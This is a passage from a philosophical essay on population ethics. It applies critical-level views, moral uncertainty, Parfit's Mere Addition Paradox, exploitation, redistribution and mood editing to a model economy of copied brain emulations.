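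Blackorby and colleagues prove that no theory meeting some basic conditions can avoid both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions if it also never favours adding bad lives and makes its rankings independent of how well unaffected people live. Their restricted critical-level view avoids both conclusions by giving up this independence. It uses the critical-level formula when average welfare is above the critical level, average welfare when the average is between zero and that level, and total welfare when the average is zero or below. It ranks every world in a higher band above every world in a lower one.

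The restricted view still ranks the model's world at a wage of 2.0 first, the world before copying second, and the Malthusian world last. But rankings can again depend on Euclid's welfare, because it can move the average from one band to another. Blackorby and colleagues think this dependence is worse than accepting the sadistic conclusion, and prefer the unrestricted view.

### A range instead of a level

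If any particular critical level seems arbitrary, we could use a range of levels. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* (Thornley, 2022) describes the view that adding a life improves a population only if the life's welfare is above a fixed range. If the life's welfare is within the range, the new population is "incommensurable" with the original, meaning it is neither better nor worse than the original, nor exactly as good.

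The idea develops Parfit's suggestion that two outcomes can be imprecisely equal. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, explains it by comparing Einstein and Bach. Perhaps neither was the greater genius. If Bach had finished *The Art of Fugue*, he would have been slightly greater than he was, but still not greater than Einstein. So the two weren't exactly equal, because improving one of two exactly equal things always makes it better than the other. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz defends a view of this kind, on which adding people whose welfare is within a neutral range makes the world neither better nor worse.

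To apply the view, we compare two worlds using every critical level in the range. World $A$ is at least as good as world $B$ if

$$\sum_{i \in A}(W_i - \alpha) \;\ge\; \sum_{j \in B}(W_j - \alpha) \quad\text{for every } \alpha \text{ in the range}$$

If some levels favour $A$ and others favour $B$, neither is better. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show that under plausible conditions these levels must form an interval. Suppose that adding a life at 0 or at 1 would make things neither better nor worse. If adding a life at 0.5 made things better, adding one at 1 would surely make them better too. If adding one at 0.5 made things worse, adding one at 0 would also make them worse. Both results contradict the supposition, so 0.5 must also be one of these levels.

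If the range runs from 0 to 1, the world at a wage of 2.0 is better than the world before copying at every level in the range, so it is better overall. The world at a wage of 1.0 is better at levels below 0.73 and worse at levels above it, so it is neither better nor worse than the world before copying. The Malthusian world is also neither better nor worse, even though it is better at less than 2% of the levels in the range.

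The range softens the sadistic conclusion. Adding a thousand people at −5 is no longer better than adding 10,000 at 0.1, because it is worse if the critical level is 0. But it isn't worse overall either, because it is better if the critical level is 1. A view on which adding the 10,000 good lives isn't better still seems mistaken.

John Broome objects that the incommensurability has no good explanation. Options usually seem incommensurable because different values conflict. He uses Sartre's example of a student who must choose between fighting in a war and staying home to care for his mother, and who can't weigh patriotism precisely against love. Adding people doesn't seem to involve this kind of conflict, because it only produces more of whatever makes lives good. Nebel agrees, but would look for incommensurability within a life, among different dimensions of wellbeing. This might explain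 why no number of barely good lives could contain as much wellbeing as some number of excellent ones.

The imprecision may instead be in how good a life is for the person who lives it. In *Getting Personal*, Rabinowicz examines this personal interpretation of neutrality and finds that it has worrying implications for views with a neutral range. On this interpretation, the neutral income for emulations would be a band instead of an exact figure, and many emulations near subsistence could fall within it.

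### Choosing between incommensurable worlds

Suppose a council has to decide between banning emulation and allowing free copying. On the critical-range view above, the Malthusian world is neither better nor worse than the world before copying, so the council can't decide by asking which outcome is better. The two outcomes aren't equally good either, because they would still be incommensurable if the ban also made each human slightly happier. The council would have to rely on other considerations, such as whether the emulations consented or whether a ban would violate anyone's rights.

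The view is more helpful if the council has more options. A world with 625 emulations at a wage of 2.0 is better than both the world before copying and the Malthusian one at every level in the range. If the council can bring about that world, it should rule out both the ban and free copying. It would still have to choose between 625 emulations and 2,500, because the larger population is better at levels below 0.5 and the smaller one is better at levels above 0.5.

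The council could also go wrong through a series of choices that each look acceptable. It might start with a plan for 625 emulations, replace it with a plan for 2,500, and then replace that with a complete ban. Neither replacement is worse than what it replaced, but the ban is worse than the original plan. The council can avoid this by remembering which options it has given up, though it is strange that those should matter if its only aim is the best outcome.

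Neutral additions can also cancel out real harms, which is why philosophers call this kind of neutrality "greedy". Suppose a firm's activities lower the welfare of each of the 100 original humans by 1 and add 1,000 emulations with a welfare of 0.5 each. The harm to the humans alone is a loss of 100. With the emulations included, the change is a gain of 400 at a critical level of 0 and a loss of 600 at a critical level of 1. It is therefore neither better nor worse than leaving everyone alone, so adding supposedly neutral lives has removed our reason to object on behalf of the humans who were harmed.

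### Acting without knowing which theory is true

All of these theories have implications that most people find hard to accept, so it would be reasonable to have some confidence in several of them. Greaves and Ord point out in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that if we act on the theory we think most likely, but have only 10% confidence in it, we might choose an option we are 90% sure is much worse.

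One approach is to treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. For each option, we multiply the value that each theory assigns to it by our confidence in that theory, and add up the results. We then rank the options by this total, their expected moral value. Theories on which more is at stake therefore have more influence on the ranking, just as a small risk of fire is a good reason to insure a house.

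Suppose someone is 90% confident in the average view and 10% confident in the total view. Moving from the world before copying to the Malthusian world lowers the average by 2.95 and raises the total by 161. If we take these numbers at face value, the expected change is

$$0.1 \times 161 - 0.9 \times 2.95 \approx 13$$

She should therefore favour the Malthusian world, even though she is 90% sure that it is worse. Even 2% confidence in the total view would be enough. If both worlds were a thousand times larger, the average would still fall by 2.95 but the total would rise by 161,000, so confidence of about 1 in 55,000 would be enough.

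Greaves and Ord show a similar result for variable-value views and for views that count only people who already exist or will exist anyway. As the number of possible future people grows, the stakes on the total view grow without limit, while any reasons these other views give against adding people stay bounded. In one example, humanity can expect to last another million years, and people alive today can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The total view favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it, so about 1% confidence in the total view is enough to justify the sacrifice.

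The method depends heavily on how we compare units of value across theories. If we wanted a one-unit improvement for one of the original 100 humans to count equally on the total and average views, we would have to multiply the average view's figures by 100, because the improvement raises the average by only 0.01. Moving to the Malthusian world would then be a loss of 295 on the average view, and she would need about 65% confidence in the total view to favour the move. If we made both worlds a thousand times larger and set the scale the same way, she would still need about 65%. Greaves and Ord's result requires a scale that stays fixed as the population grows, and it isn't obvious that we should use one.

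Their argument that very large numbers favour the total view also assumes that extra people don't make everyone's lives worse. In the model, total welfare peaks at about 3,800 emulations, so copying beyond that point weakens the total view's support for the emulation world.

Some people will think that a theory they consider very unlikely shouldn't control their decisions, however high the stakes would be if it were true. Greaves and Ord discuss Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you an immense reward. If the reward is large enough, maximising expected value could require you to hand over the wallet, which seems wrong. They accept that their method might need changing for extreme cases like this, but they don't think the total view is such a case. Given the state of the debate, they think an honest enquirer should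 have at least about 1% confidence in total and critical-level views, which is closer to the chance of needing home insurance than to the chance that the mugger is telling the truth.

Critical-range views don't fit into the calculation as it stands, because Greaves and Ord set aside theories that leave some outcomes unranked. Critical-level views do fit, and a larger population doesn't give the total view an advantage over them, because their scores also grow in proportion to the population. Dividing confidence among several critical-level views has the same effect as placing it all in one view whose level is the average of theirs, weighted by the confidence in each. The total view is a critical-level view with a level of zero, so 40% confidence in it and 10% in a view with a level of 1 have the same effect as 50% confidence in a view with a level of 0.2.

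Greaves and Ord doubt that this makes much difference to decisions about extinction or settling space, because future people would probably live well above the averaged level. But they warn that it could reverse the conclusion if the additional lives were mediocre, as they are at bare subsistence. The Malthusian world is better than the world before copying only if the critical level is below 0.016. Someone with 98% confidence in the total view and 2% in a critical level of 1 has an averaged level of 0.02, so she should prefer the world before copying. She would need more than 73% confidence in the critical level of 1 to prefer it to the world where emulations earn 1.0.

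## Rich retired humans beside poor emulations

When emulations in the model economy earn 1.0 each, the 100 humans live on 25 units of output apiece and do no work. Every human is richer than before anyone made a copy, and all 2,500 emulations have lives somewhat better than neutral. But an argument of Parfit's suggests that if this world is an improvement, so is one where everyone lives on less than a fifth of what the humans started with.

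### From A to B

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, imagines a past century in which nobody has crossed the Atlantic. In world A, people on one side live very well and the other side is empty. World A+ is the same, except that an equally large group lives across the ocean. They are worse off than the first group, but their lives are well worth living. World B has as many people as A+, all at one level, which is a little lower than the first group's and much higher than the second's. The argument has three steps:

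1. A+ is not worse than A, because the extra people have good lives and harm nobody.
2. B is better than A+, because the worse-off people gain more than the others lose.
3. So B is not worse than A.

Parfit calls this the Mere Addition Paradox, because most people accept the first two steps and still believe that B is worse than A. Some people say they have no opinion about whether it would have been better if the group across the ocean had never existed. Parfit asks them to imagine instead that torturers keep the extra people alive in agony. Everyone agrees that this world is worse than A, so we can judge whether adding people makes things worse. Few of us would say that adding the extra people in A+ does.

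In the model, A is the world before copying and A+ is the world at a wage of 1.0. B has the same output as A+ but divides it equally among all 2,600 people, so each gets 1.92.

| World | Welfare of each human | Welfare of each emulation | Sum | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3.0 | – | 300 | 3.0 |
| A+ | 3.9 | 0.7 | 2,120 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.35 | 1.35 | 3,500 | 1.35 |

The model makes the first step stronger, because the humans gain from the addition. Huemer calls this "benign addition". In his version, a million people have a welfare of 100. The first change raises them to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1, and the second puts all 100 million at 3. He thinks each change is an improvement, so the last world is better than the first. Everyone who would exist in either of the first two worlds would prefer the second out of self-interest. Someone who counts only the people who exist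 in both should still prefer the second, because the original million gain.

The argument can look like a trick, because the humans accept the emulations as harmless and then lose most of their income to them. Parfit answers that we can suppose A+ is how things actually turned out, and that nobody ever shares anything. It is still hard to believe that it would have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, or that sharing would have made things worse.

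That answer works for comparing outcomes, but it doesn't help a human who has to decide beforehand whether to allow copying. If she expects to share equally afterwards, copying will cost her four-fifths of her income. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes a similar argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar against creating beings whose claims would outweigh ours, because we might then owe them nearly everything we have.

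### Which step to reject

On the total view, both steps are improvements and B is the best of the three worlds. On the average view, the first step makes things worse, because the emulations bring the average down. Parfit objects that the average view could imply that it would be best if only the best-off nation, perhaps the Norwegians, had children in future.

On a critical-level view, the first step of Parfit's route from A to B fails if the critical level is above 0.73. But A is better than B only if the level is above about 1.28. Someone who sets the level between those two values can therefore reject Parfit's route and still think B is better. At a level of 1, for example, B scores 900 and A scores 200.

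If the critical levels range from 0 to 1, A+ is not worse than A, so the first step holds. B is better than A because it scores higher at every level in that range. If the range is instead 0 to 2, neither A nor B is better than the other.

If we count only people who exist in both of the worlds we compare, the rankings of A, A+ and B form a cycle. A+ is better than A because the humans gain. A+ and B contain the same people, so everyone counts and B is better. But only the humans exist in both A and B, and they are better off in A, so A is better than B.

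Huemer argues that circular preferences like these are irrational. A council that held them would pay a small fee to replace plan A with A+, another to replace A+ with B, and a third to return to A. We can also adapt his argument about combining unrelated outcomes to three distant planets, one with each plan. If the planet with A changes to A+, the one with A+ changes to B and the one with B changes to A, every planet seems to improve, yet there is still one planet with each plan. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, reject the principle that "better than" can't go in circles, though Huemer notes that even Temkin acknowledges its wide appeal.

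To reject the second step, we would have to think the humans' loss matters more than the emulations' gain. In the model, sharing lowers the humans' total welfare by about 260 units and raises the emulations' by about 1,630. Parfit calls the view that the best-off people matter most "Elitism" and describes it as "morally monstrous". He has more sympathy for "Perfectionism", his name for the view that no amount of muzak and potatoes can make up for losing Mozart, though he says it sometimes seems "crazy".

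A perfectionist might prefer A+ if rich humans were the only ones with time to write symphonies. But in B, each emulation has almost four times its running cost, which would pay for a lot of leisure. A world with 2,600 people who have some spare time might well produce more great music than one with 100 people whose time is all free.

### Are the emulations merely added?

Parfit specifies that the inequality in A+ involves no social injustice, since an ocean separates the two groups and neither knows that the other exists. In another version, the two groups live in one society, and one is worse off only because its members are deaf.

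The humans depend on the emulations, so the two groups are not like populations separated by an ocean. Each human has 25 because emulations operate the equipment that humans own. If every emulation stopped and the humans went back to work, output would fall from 5,000 to 1,000. We need to know whether this division of output is fair before we treat the emulations as a mere addition.

If the arrangement is unfair, the first step might fail, because injustice could make A+ worse than A despite its extra good lives. But this doesn't show that A is better than B. The 2,500 emulations could instead live on a distant planet, where they earn 1.0 each because resources are scarce, while the humans get 25 each from a discovery of their own. Nobody would then treat anyone unjustly, everyone's welfare would be the same as in A+, and the argument would work as before. Huemer avoids the problem by comparing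 worlds only "with respect to utility", leaving justice aside. Exploitation could therefore be a good objection to how an emulation economy divides its output, but it doesn't answer Parfit's argument.

### Do the owners exploit the emulations?

On an account associated with Marx, owners exploit workers when they live on output that the workers produce but aren't paid for. The humans in A+ do this, since they take half of output without working. A defender of the market could reply that each emulation is paid exactly what its work adds, because if one quits, output falls by 1.0, which is its wage.

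However, if all the emulations quit and the humans took over their work, output would fall by 4,000, which is more than the 2,500 the emulations earn in wages. The owners can make a similar point about their capital, because nobody could produce anything without it. The amount the last worker adds to output explains the market wage, but it doesn't determine how two groups should divide what they can only produce together.

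Others think exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, even in a deal that benefits both sides. Suppose a boat owner finds a swimmer drifting out to sea and demands the swimmer's life savings to rescue him. The swimmer is better off if he accepts, but the boat owner still wrongs him. By this standard, copying emulations could be exploitative even if both humans and emulations gain from it, depending on how they divide the gain.

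We can measure the humans' gain by the rise in their total income since before copying, and the emulations' gain by their wages above running costs. At a wage of 2.0, the humans get about 21% of the combined gain. At 1.0 they get 55%, and at 0.5 they get all of it. The difference per person is much larger. In A+, each human has gained 15 and each emulation 0.5.

The swimmer would have been in danger whether or not the boat owner came along, but an emulation exists and needs a wage only because someone decided to copy it. People who create someone in need usually have more responsibility for her than a passer-by does. A firm could say it rescued the emulation from not existing, but that defence would also excuse the parents of Kavka's slave child.

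Competition doesn't force owners in A+ to pay the market wage, because they own their capital outright. This matters because they might also say that the market sets wages, so no individual is to blame. Each human owns one unit of capital and employs 25 emulations, paying them 1 each and keeping 25. She could pay them 1.6 each and keep 10, as much as she had before copying. A firm that had borrowed to buy its equipment couldn't do this, because its lenders would want the market return.

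If every owner did this, each human would have a welfare of 3.0, as in A, and each emulation would have 1.16. The sum would be about 3,210, nearly four-fifths of the way from A+ to B. A human who wouldn't agree to copying if it made her poor would also have less reason to object to this arrangement, since she would end up no worse off than she began.

Owners could argue that they owe nothing because, like retirees, they live on what they or their parents saved. But if a human had 250 copies made of herself, they would all remember earning the savings she lives on. She could reply that remembering work doesn't make someone the owner of what it earned, but she would then have to accept that a copy that remembers signing a loan agreement doesn't owe the debt.

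### Living as equals

Relational egalitarians care less about how much people have than about whether they can deal with one another as equals. In a passage that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson suggests that poverty hurts less when nearly everyone is poor, because it doesn't carry the same low status. This may be true among emulations, but it doesn't address the power that the human owners have over them.

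Caplan objects to Hanson calling humans "marginalized". He says nobody would use that word for foragers and subsistence farmers if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. He expects humans to be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and compares them to shareholders. This should reassure human readers, as he intends, but for a relational egalitarian, the main thing wrong with A+ is that a small hereditary class owns everything and controls the government.

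Giving everyone a vote would shift power to the emulations, who outnumber humans 25 to 1 in A+. Shulman and Bostrom point out that emulations could then control transfers and the system of property rights. Anyone could also win elections by making more voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. But if all 2,500 emulations came from ten humans, the emulations would then be 96% of the population with less than a tenth of the votes.

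A large population with no property and little political power might eventually take what it wants. Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. Over a hundred generations, which might pass in one calendar year, the chance would be about 40%. This assumes the risk never falls, but Caplan argues at Econlib that it would probably rise as emulations developed a separate identity.

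Hanson argued in 1994 that violence is more common between separated groups than between groups that live and trade together. He therefore recommended letting emulations live and work among humans, and warned that treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily could be very unwise. Owning a share of the capital would also give emulations a reason to defend property rights.

### Who should pay whom?

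At Econlib, Caplan calls Hanson's scenario "very bright" for biological humans. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, but says that if they were, their lives would be hard, "if not hellish". In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, he says that robots without mental states would no more "consume wages" than his toaster can "eat bread". If emulations are not conscious, A+ is A with richer humans, and the transfers that produce B would make the only people in the world poor without benefiting anyone.

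Without transfers, not every human would be rich. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so most humans would gain if they owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. People who rely on wages could prepare by trading a fraction of their future earnings for shares in mutual funds. If voters demanded more help, he would rather tax copies and compensate the losers than ban copies. But he noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

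Suppose ten of the 100 humans in A+ own nothing, and the government wants to replace the 5 units each has lost in wages. It can raise these 50 units with a 2% tax on either wages or rents. The tax on wages reduces the emulations' total welfare by about 50 units, while the tax on rents reduces the total welfare of the other 90 humans by less than 2. Even if the humans without capital deserve compensation, there is no good reason to make the emulations pay for it when the owners have gained so much.

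In *Em Redistribution*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that ordinary redistribution would mostly go from humans to emulations, because typical emulations would have less money than even the poorest humans. But most humans might create only a few emulations and give each a comfortable income, while a small number would be the originals of huge clans whose members earn near-subsistence wages. Transfers from rich individuals to poor ones would then move money from the descendants of less successful humans to the descendants of more successful ones.

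This is a reason to tax the originals of large clans if they got rich from copying, but a weak reason not to help their copies, because having a million relatives does not make a poor emulation less poor. Hanson also doubts that there would be much redistribution between clans. Governments today mostly try to reduce differences in average income between families within a country, and those differences would be small between clans if wages were near subsistence.

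It isn't obvious what equal sharing would mean for people with very different living costs. Shulman and Bostrom say that if the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds when energy is scarce. This problem doesn't arise in the model because everyone has a neutral income of 0.5. If a human's neutral income were 2.0 instead, the equal incomes in B would leave humans slightly below neutral. Equal welfare would then require an income of about 6.9 for each human and about 1.7 for each emulation.

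Humans might claim special treatment for their own kind, just as states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression. Even favouring those closest to us could benefit emulations, since someone might have stronger ties to an emulated colleague than to a human stranger.

As a compromise, they consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. They think humans might find this at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. In the model, 0.01% of output in A+ would give each human only 0.005. To give each human 10, output would have to be 10,000 times what it was before copying. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson assumes, that growth would take a little over thirteen months. Until then, humans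 would need a much larger share to get 10 each.

### Sharing without a limit

B is stable only if nobody makes more copies. One more emulation would add 1.0 to output and receive a share of 1.92, so the others would lose 0.92 between them. If a clan of 250 made the copy, the new member would have 1.42 left after running costs, and the rest of the clan would lose only about 0.09 in total. Every clan would therefore gain by making a copy.

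If equal sharing continues, copying can go on until there are about 40,000 emulations and everyone's share is 0.5. If the emulations doubled every month, they would get from B to this point in four months. Everyone, including the humans, would then have zero welfare, and the total view would rank this world below A and equal to an empty world. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about a universal basic income. If digital minds can multiply freely and have an equal claim to it, the payment has to fall towards what a machine needs to survive, which could be too little for a human.

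A smaller payment to each emulation has a similar problem. Without payments, copying stops at 10,000 emulations with an income of 0.5. If the owners pay every emulation 0.1, copying stops at about 15,600, when the wage is 0.4. Each emulation still has 0.5 to live on, so the payment adds about 5,600 emulations without making any of them less poor. Malthus objected to England's Poor Laws on similar grounds.

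Giving away capital once works much better than paying everyone who arrives. Suppose the 2,600 people in A+ each receive an equal share of the capital, and later copies receive none. Copying still lowers the wage to 0.5, but it also doubles total rents to 5,000, so each shareholder collects 1.92. The 2,500 original emulations also earn the wage, which gives them 2.42 each. The sum of welfare is about 4,080, higher than in B, though at a critical level of 1 this world is much worse than B. The other 7,500 emulations have only their wage of 0.5, and they could complain about the shareholders just as the first 2,500 could have complained about the humans.

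## Editing feelings instead of raising incomes

Even after the people in A+ share out the capital, 7,500 later copies live on 0.5 each. Someone who can't raise the copies' incomes might try to change how it feels to live on them. Affect is the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience, including mood. An emulation's affect depends on the state of a program, which people can edit.

### Happiness without more income

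Peter McCluskey suggested editing feelings in a 2009 post on Bayesian Investor Blog, after some of Hanson's posts made him wonder how the future could be better than the Repugnant Conclusion. He saw no reason to assume that filling the world with minds until resources run out would leave each one with a life barely worth living. If minds are software, somebody could design one to be very happy with barely enough computing time to keep running. He blamed what people find repugnant on evolution, which produced creatures that suffer when they have fewer resources than they evolved to use. He wrote that a respectable civilisation would "engineer away the conflict between average utilitarianism and total utilitarianism".

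The philosopher David Pearce described a grander version in 2007, in BLTC's *Population Ethics, Aggregate Welfare, and the Repugnant Conclusion*. He imagines trillions of people living on Earth in a shared virtual reality, with enriched reward circuits that make each of them far happier than anyone today. He prefers "gradients" of bliss, where some moments still feel better than others but even the worst are pleasant, to "wireheading", the direct and endless stimulation of the brain's reward centres, which he thinks is evolutionarily unstable and socially implausible. Pearce's people are living brains in vats, though, and he warns that uploading might produce zombies with no experience at all, in which case editing an emulation's mood would do nothing for it.

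In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom explain why there might be so much room for improvement. Evolution has limited how much pleasure humans feel. We enjoy food mainly when we are hungry, most pleasures fade with repetition, and not everyone can have high status. A designer could loosen these limits and shift a mind's experience towards pleasure. More speculatively, they could also widen the range of feeling. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many, so evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures.

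### The model economy in a better mood

Suppose an edit adds 3 to the welfare of every emulation in the model economy, at every income:

$$u(y) = \ln\frac{y}{0.5} + 3$$

That raises its welfare as much as multiplying its income by about 20 would, so an emulation with an income of 0.5 now has the same welfare as one of the original humans with an income of 10.

| World | Sum of welfare | Average | Score at a critical level of 1 |
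|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before copying | 300 | 3.00 | 200 |
| 625 edited emulations, wage 2.0 | 3,060 | 4.22 | 2,340 |
| 2,500 edited emulations, wage 1.0 | 9,620 | 3.70 | 7,020 |
| 10,000 edited emulations, wage 0.5 | 30,460 | 3.02 | 20,360 |

The total, average and critical-level views all now rank the Malthusian world above the world before copying. The average view only just does, because it requires a lift of at least 2.98, while the critical-level view requires 0.98. The views still differ on the best number of emulations. On the average view it is 625, while the other two would favor even more than 10,000 if everyone shared the rents.

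A smaller edit might not make anyone happier. In the earlier example, emulations with a neutral income of 0.8 stop copying themselves when there are about 3,900 of them, because they won't create bad lives. Raising everyone's mood by 0.2 lowers the neutral income to about 0.65. Copying then resumes until the wage also falls to 0.65, at which point there are about 5,800 emulations, and their welfare is zero, as before. Extra copying cancels out the first 0.47 of any improvement in mood. By then the wage has fallen to the running cost, so further improvements do make emulations happier.

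### Could anyone make the edit?

Hanson's scenario allows only limited tweaks to emulations, so he thinks they are more likely to have a weaker interest in art, sex or parenting than to lose any major human capacity completely. According to McCluskey, Hanson allows for moderate enhancements, at most a doubling of IQ, before further tweaks stop helping much. The early tools would therefore work more like drugs than like a way to set happiness directly.

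In *Superintelligence 22*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, the organiser doubts that a virtual drug could adjust someone's motives precisely. A commenter adds that brains are robust to problems animals meet, such as ageing or internal bleeding, but not necessarily to the changes that software allows.

Copying would make trial and error quick. Suppose one adjustment in a thousand works, and each failure leaves a copy at a welfare level of −2 for an hour before somebody stops it. A thousand tries would reduce total welfare by about 2,000 units. Giving the successful version to 10,000 emulations would add 30,000 units an hour, so on the total view the gains would make up for the failures in four minutes. Bradley and Saad would object that the later emulations' happiness can't justify what the engineers did to the earlier ones.

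The lift might also fade as the brain adapts. If it halved every subjective month, an initial lift of 3 would average only 0.36 over the first year, too little to satisfy the average view or a critical level of 1. But a task copy that runs for an hour has no time to adapt, so if an employer starts every copy from the same edited archive, each one gets the full lift.

Brain stimulation is the closest anyone has come to such an edit. In experiments that began in the 1950s, rats repeatedly pressed levers to stimulate parts of their own brains, sometimes instead of eating. Pearce first cites this stimulation as evidence that lifelong pleasure is possible, because its effect doesn't wear off. He then corrects himself, noting that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems and that the lasting effect was on wanting. An engineer who turned up the wrong system could produce an emulation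 that craves its next task but doesn't enjoy it. The emulation would probably work very hard, so its employer might never look for the mistake.

### Learning without bad moods

Raising an emulation's mood doesn't have to stop it from learning. Suppose an hour of drafting feels like 0.2 and an hour of arguing with a client feels like −1. An edit that adds 3 to both raises them to 3.2 and 2. The gap between them is the same, so the emulation has just as much reason to avoid the argument. This is why Pearce wants gradients of bliss rather than uniform bliss.

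A human brain may not be capable of the whole shift, though. If the best hour it can produce is worth 4, everything that used to feel better than 1 would now feel equally good. The emulation would no longer feel the difference between having a good idea and having a brilliant one, which matters a lot for an inventor but less for someone who checks invoices.

The edit also changes how an emulation feels about time. If it adds $b$ to every moment of a life of length $T$, lifetime welfare becomes

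$$W' = \int_0^T \bigl(w(t)+b\bigr)\,dt = W + bT$$

The edit preserves the ranking of tasks of equal length, but longer tasks gain more than shorter ones. Suppose a task copy can finish now and end, or prolong the job for another dull hour with a pleasure of −0.2. Before the edit, a copy that cared only about its own pleasure would finish. After the edit, the extra hour is worth 2.8, so the copy would take it. It would also have more to lose by ending, which is a problem for an economy that relies on copies not minding that they end.

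### People who feel no pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. Their repeated injuries often shorten their lives, according to MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, a US government guide for patients. A case report also called *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers without distress from the age of six months. At four she broke a bone in her foot, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed it. By the time she was five, adults had used reasoning to teach her not to bite her fingers.

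In *Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment*, Yu, Tu and colleagues (2020) describe treating a child who came to their clinic with five painless leg fractures in two years. Adults can have the same trouble. The 42-year-old man in *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy in a Patient With Congenital Insensitivity* often burned his fingers with cigarettes, and unnoticed fractures and small injuries destroyed several of his joints. His older brother, who had similar symptoms, died in an accident.

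But feeling no physical pain is different from being in a good mood. The five people in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* felt a normal range of emotions, including painful ones. Their cases show what happens when people can't feel physical pain but unhappiness can still warn them that something is wrong.

A Scottish woman comes closer to what McCluskey had in mind. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) traces her pain insensitivity to two genetic differences that seem to slow the breakdown of anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical that the body makes. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than other people's. She is talkative, happy and optimistic, and scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She has raised two children, and doctors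 found her condition only when she was 66, after a hand operation that should have hurt.

Her good mood came with drawbacks. She often smelled her skin burning before she noticed an injury, and severe arthritis in her hip caused her no pain. She forgets words in mid-sentence and mislays her keys. She says she never panics, even in a recent car accident. Her case shows that someone can be unusually happy and fearless and still manage an ordinary life. We can't tell from it whether her cheerfulness caused the memory lapses, or whether a designer could produce one without the other. We also can't tell from one survivor how many people like her died young. Habib and colleagues also report that trials of drugs that block the same enzyme had been unsuccessful, so we are still far from being able to reproduce her happiness in someone else.

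Emulations can run out of money. An emulation that earns 10% more than its running cost takes ten days to save enough for one idle day. If it doesn't worry when work becomes scarce, it may start looking for a new job too late. Other people could do some of the worrying, as the girl's family did, and a clan with a million members could presumably pay an accountant to watch their finances.

### Would competition undo the edit?

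The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes fast feedback that can be wrong, such as pain, from slow feedback that can't, such as death and bankruptcy. Editing emulations' feelings changes only the fast kind, so bankruptcy will still remove edited emulations if feeling better makes them worse at their jobs.

How much output an edited emulation can lose and still cover its running costs depends on how far its wages exceed them. If wages are 50% above running costs, it can lose a third of its output. If they are 10% above, it can lose about 9%, and if they are 1% above, only about 1%. At bare subsistence, any loss is fatal. Raising mood is therefore safest when wages are well above running costs, which is also when emulations need it least.

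If good moods make people slightly more productive, as the studies of workers suggest, employers would adopt a modest lift voluntarily. But those studies concern comedy clips and sunny weather, so they can't show that a lift of 3, which would make subsistence feel as good as twenty times the income, would also be profitable. Employers would probably stop at whatever level maximised profit, which might be well below the level that satisfies the average view.

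### A better life or a quieter one?

Suppose falling wages have pushed one of Ruth's copies slightly below its neutral income. An edit that raises its mood by 3 would make its life very good, at least by a hedonist's standards. Another edit might only stop it from complaining or thinking about quitting, while every hour felt as bad as before, but both edits would look successful to the lender.

Silencing the copy is worse than leaving it alone, because a copy that can't form the wish to quit can't cut its losses.

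We can't learn which edit the copy received by asking how it feels. We could check by reversing the edit after a week, letting the copy keep its memories, and asking whether the week was pleasant. Memory for moods is unreliable, but the copy would then be free to complain. Hanson also thinks emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. An unedited clan-mate might then feel whether the copy is as happy as it sounds, if the edit hasn't made their brains too different to match.

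### Whether feeling better is enough

For a hedonist, an edit that really raises the pleasantness of each hour by 3 is worth exactly as much as a pay rise that does the same, so after such an edit the emulation's poverty is no longer a reason to pity it.

A desire theorist should be less impressed. If Ruth's copy wants children or a free afternoon, improving its mood doesn't provide either. The direct approach on this theory is to change what the copy wants. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a mind preferences that are trivial to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Some theorists refuse to count unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. Others count a desire only if the person endorses having it, or if satisfying it affects her joy or attention. But a skilled designer could also supply the endorsement and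 the joy. Most people will see this as a problem for the theory rather than a way to help the poor.

On an objective-list theory, pleasure is only one of several goods. If it made up a third of welfare, the same edit would add 1 instead of 3. The Malthusian world would then have a total welfare of 10,460, which would still make it better than the world before copying on the total view. With a critical level of 1, it would be narrowly better, at 360 to 200. On the average view it would be worse, because average welfare would be only about 1.04.

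### Real feelings and fitting ones

Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give us any experience we liked, and thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had. Pearce replies that people would share his virtual world, so they could write novels that others read and talk to their actual friends. Hanson's emulations would also do real work with real colleagues, so Nozick's argument doesn't count for much against them.

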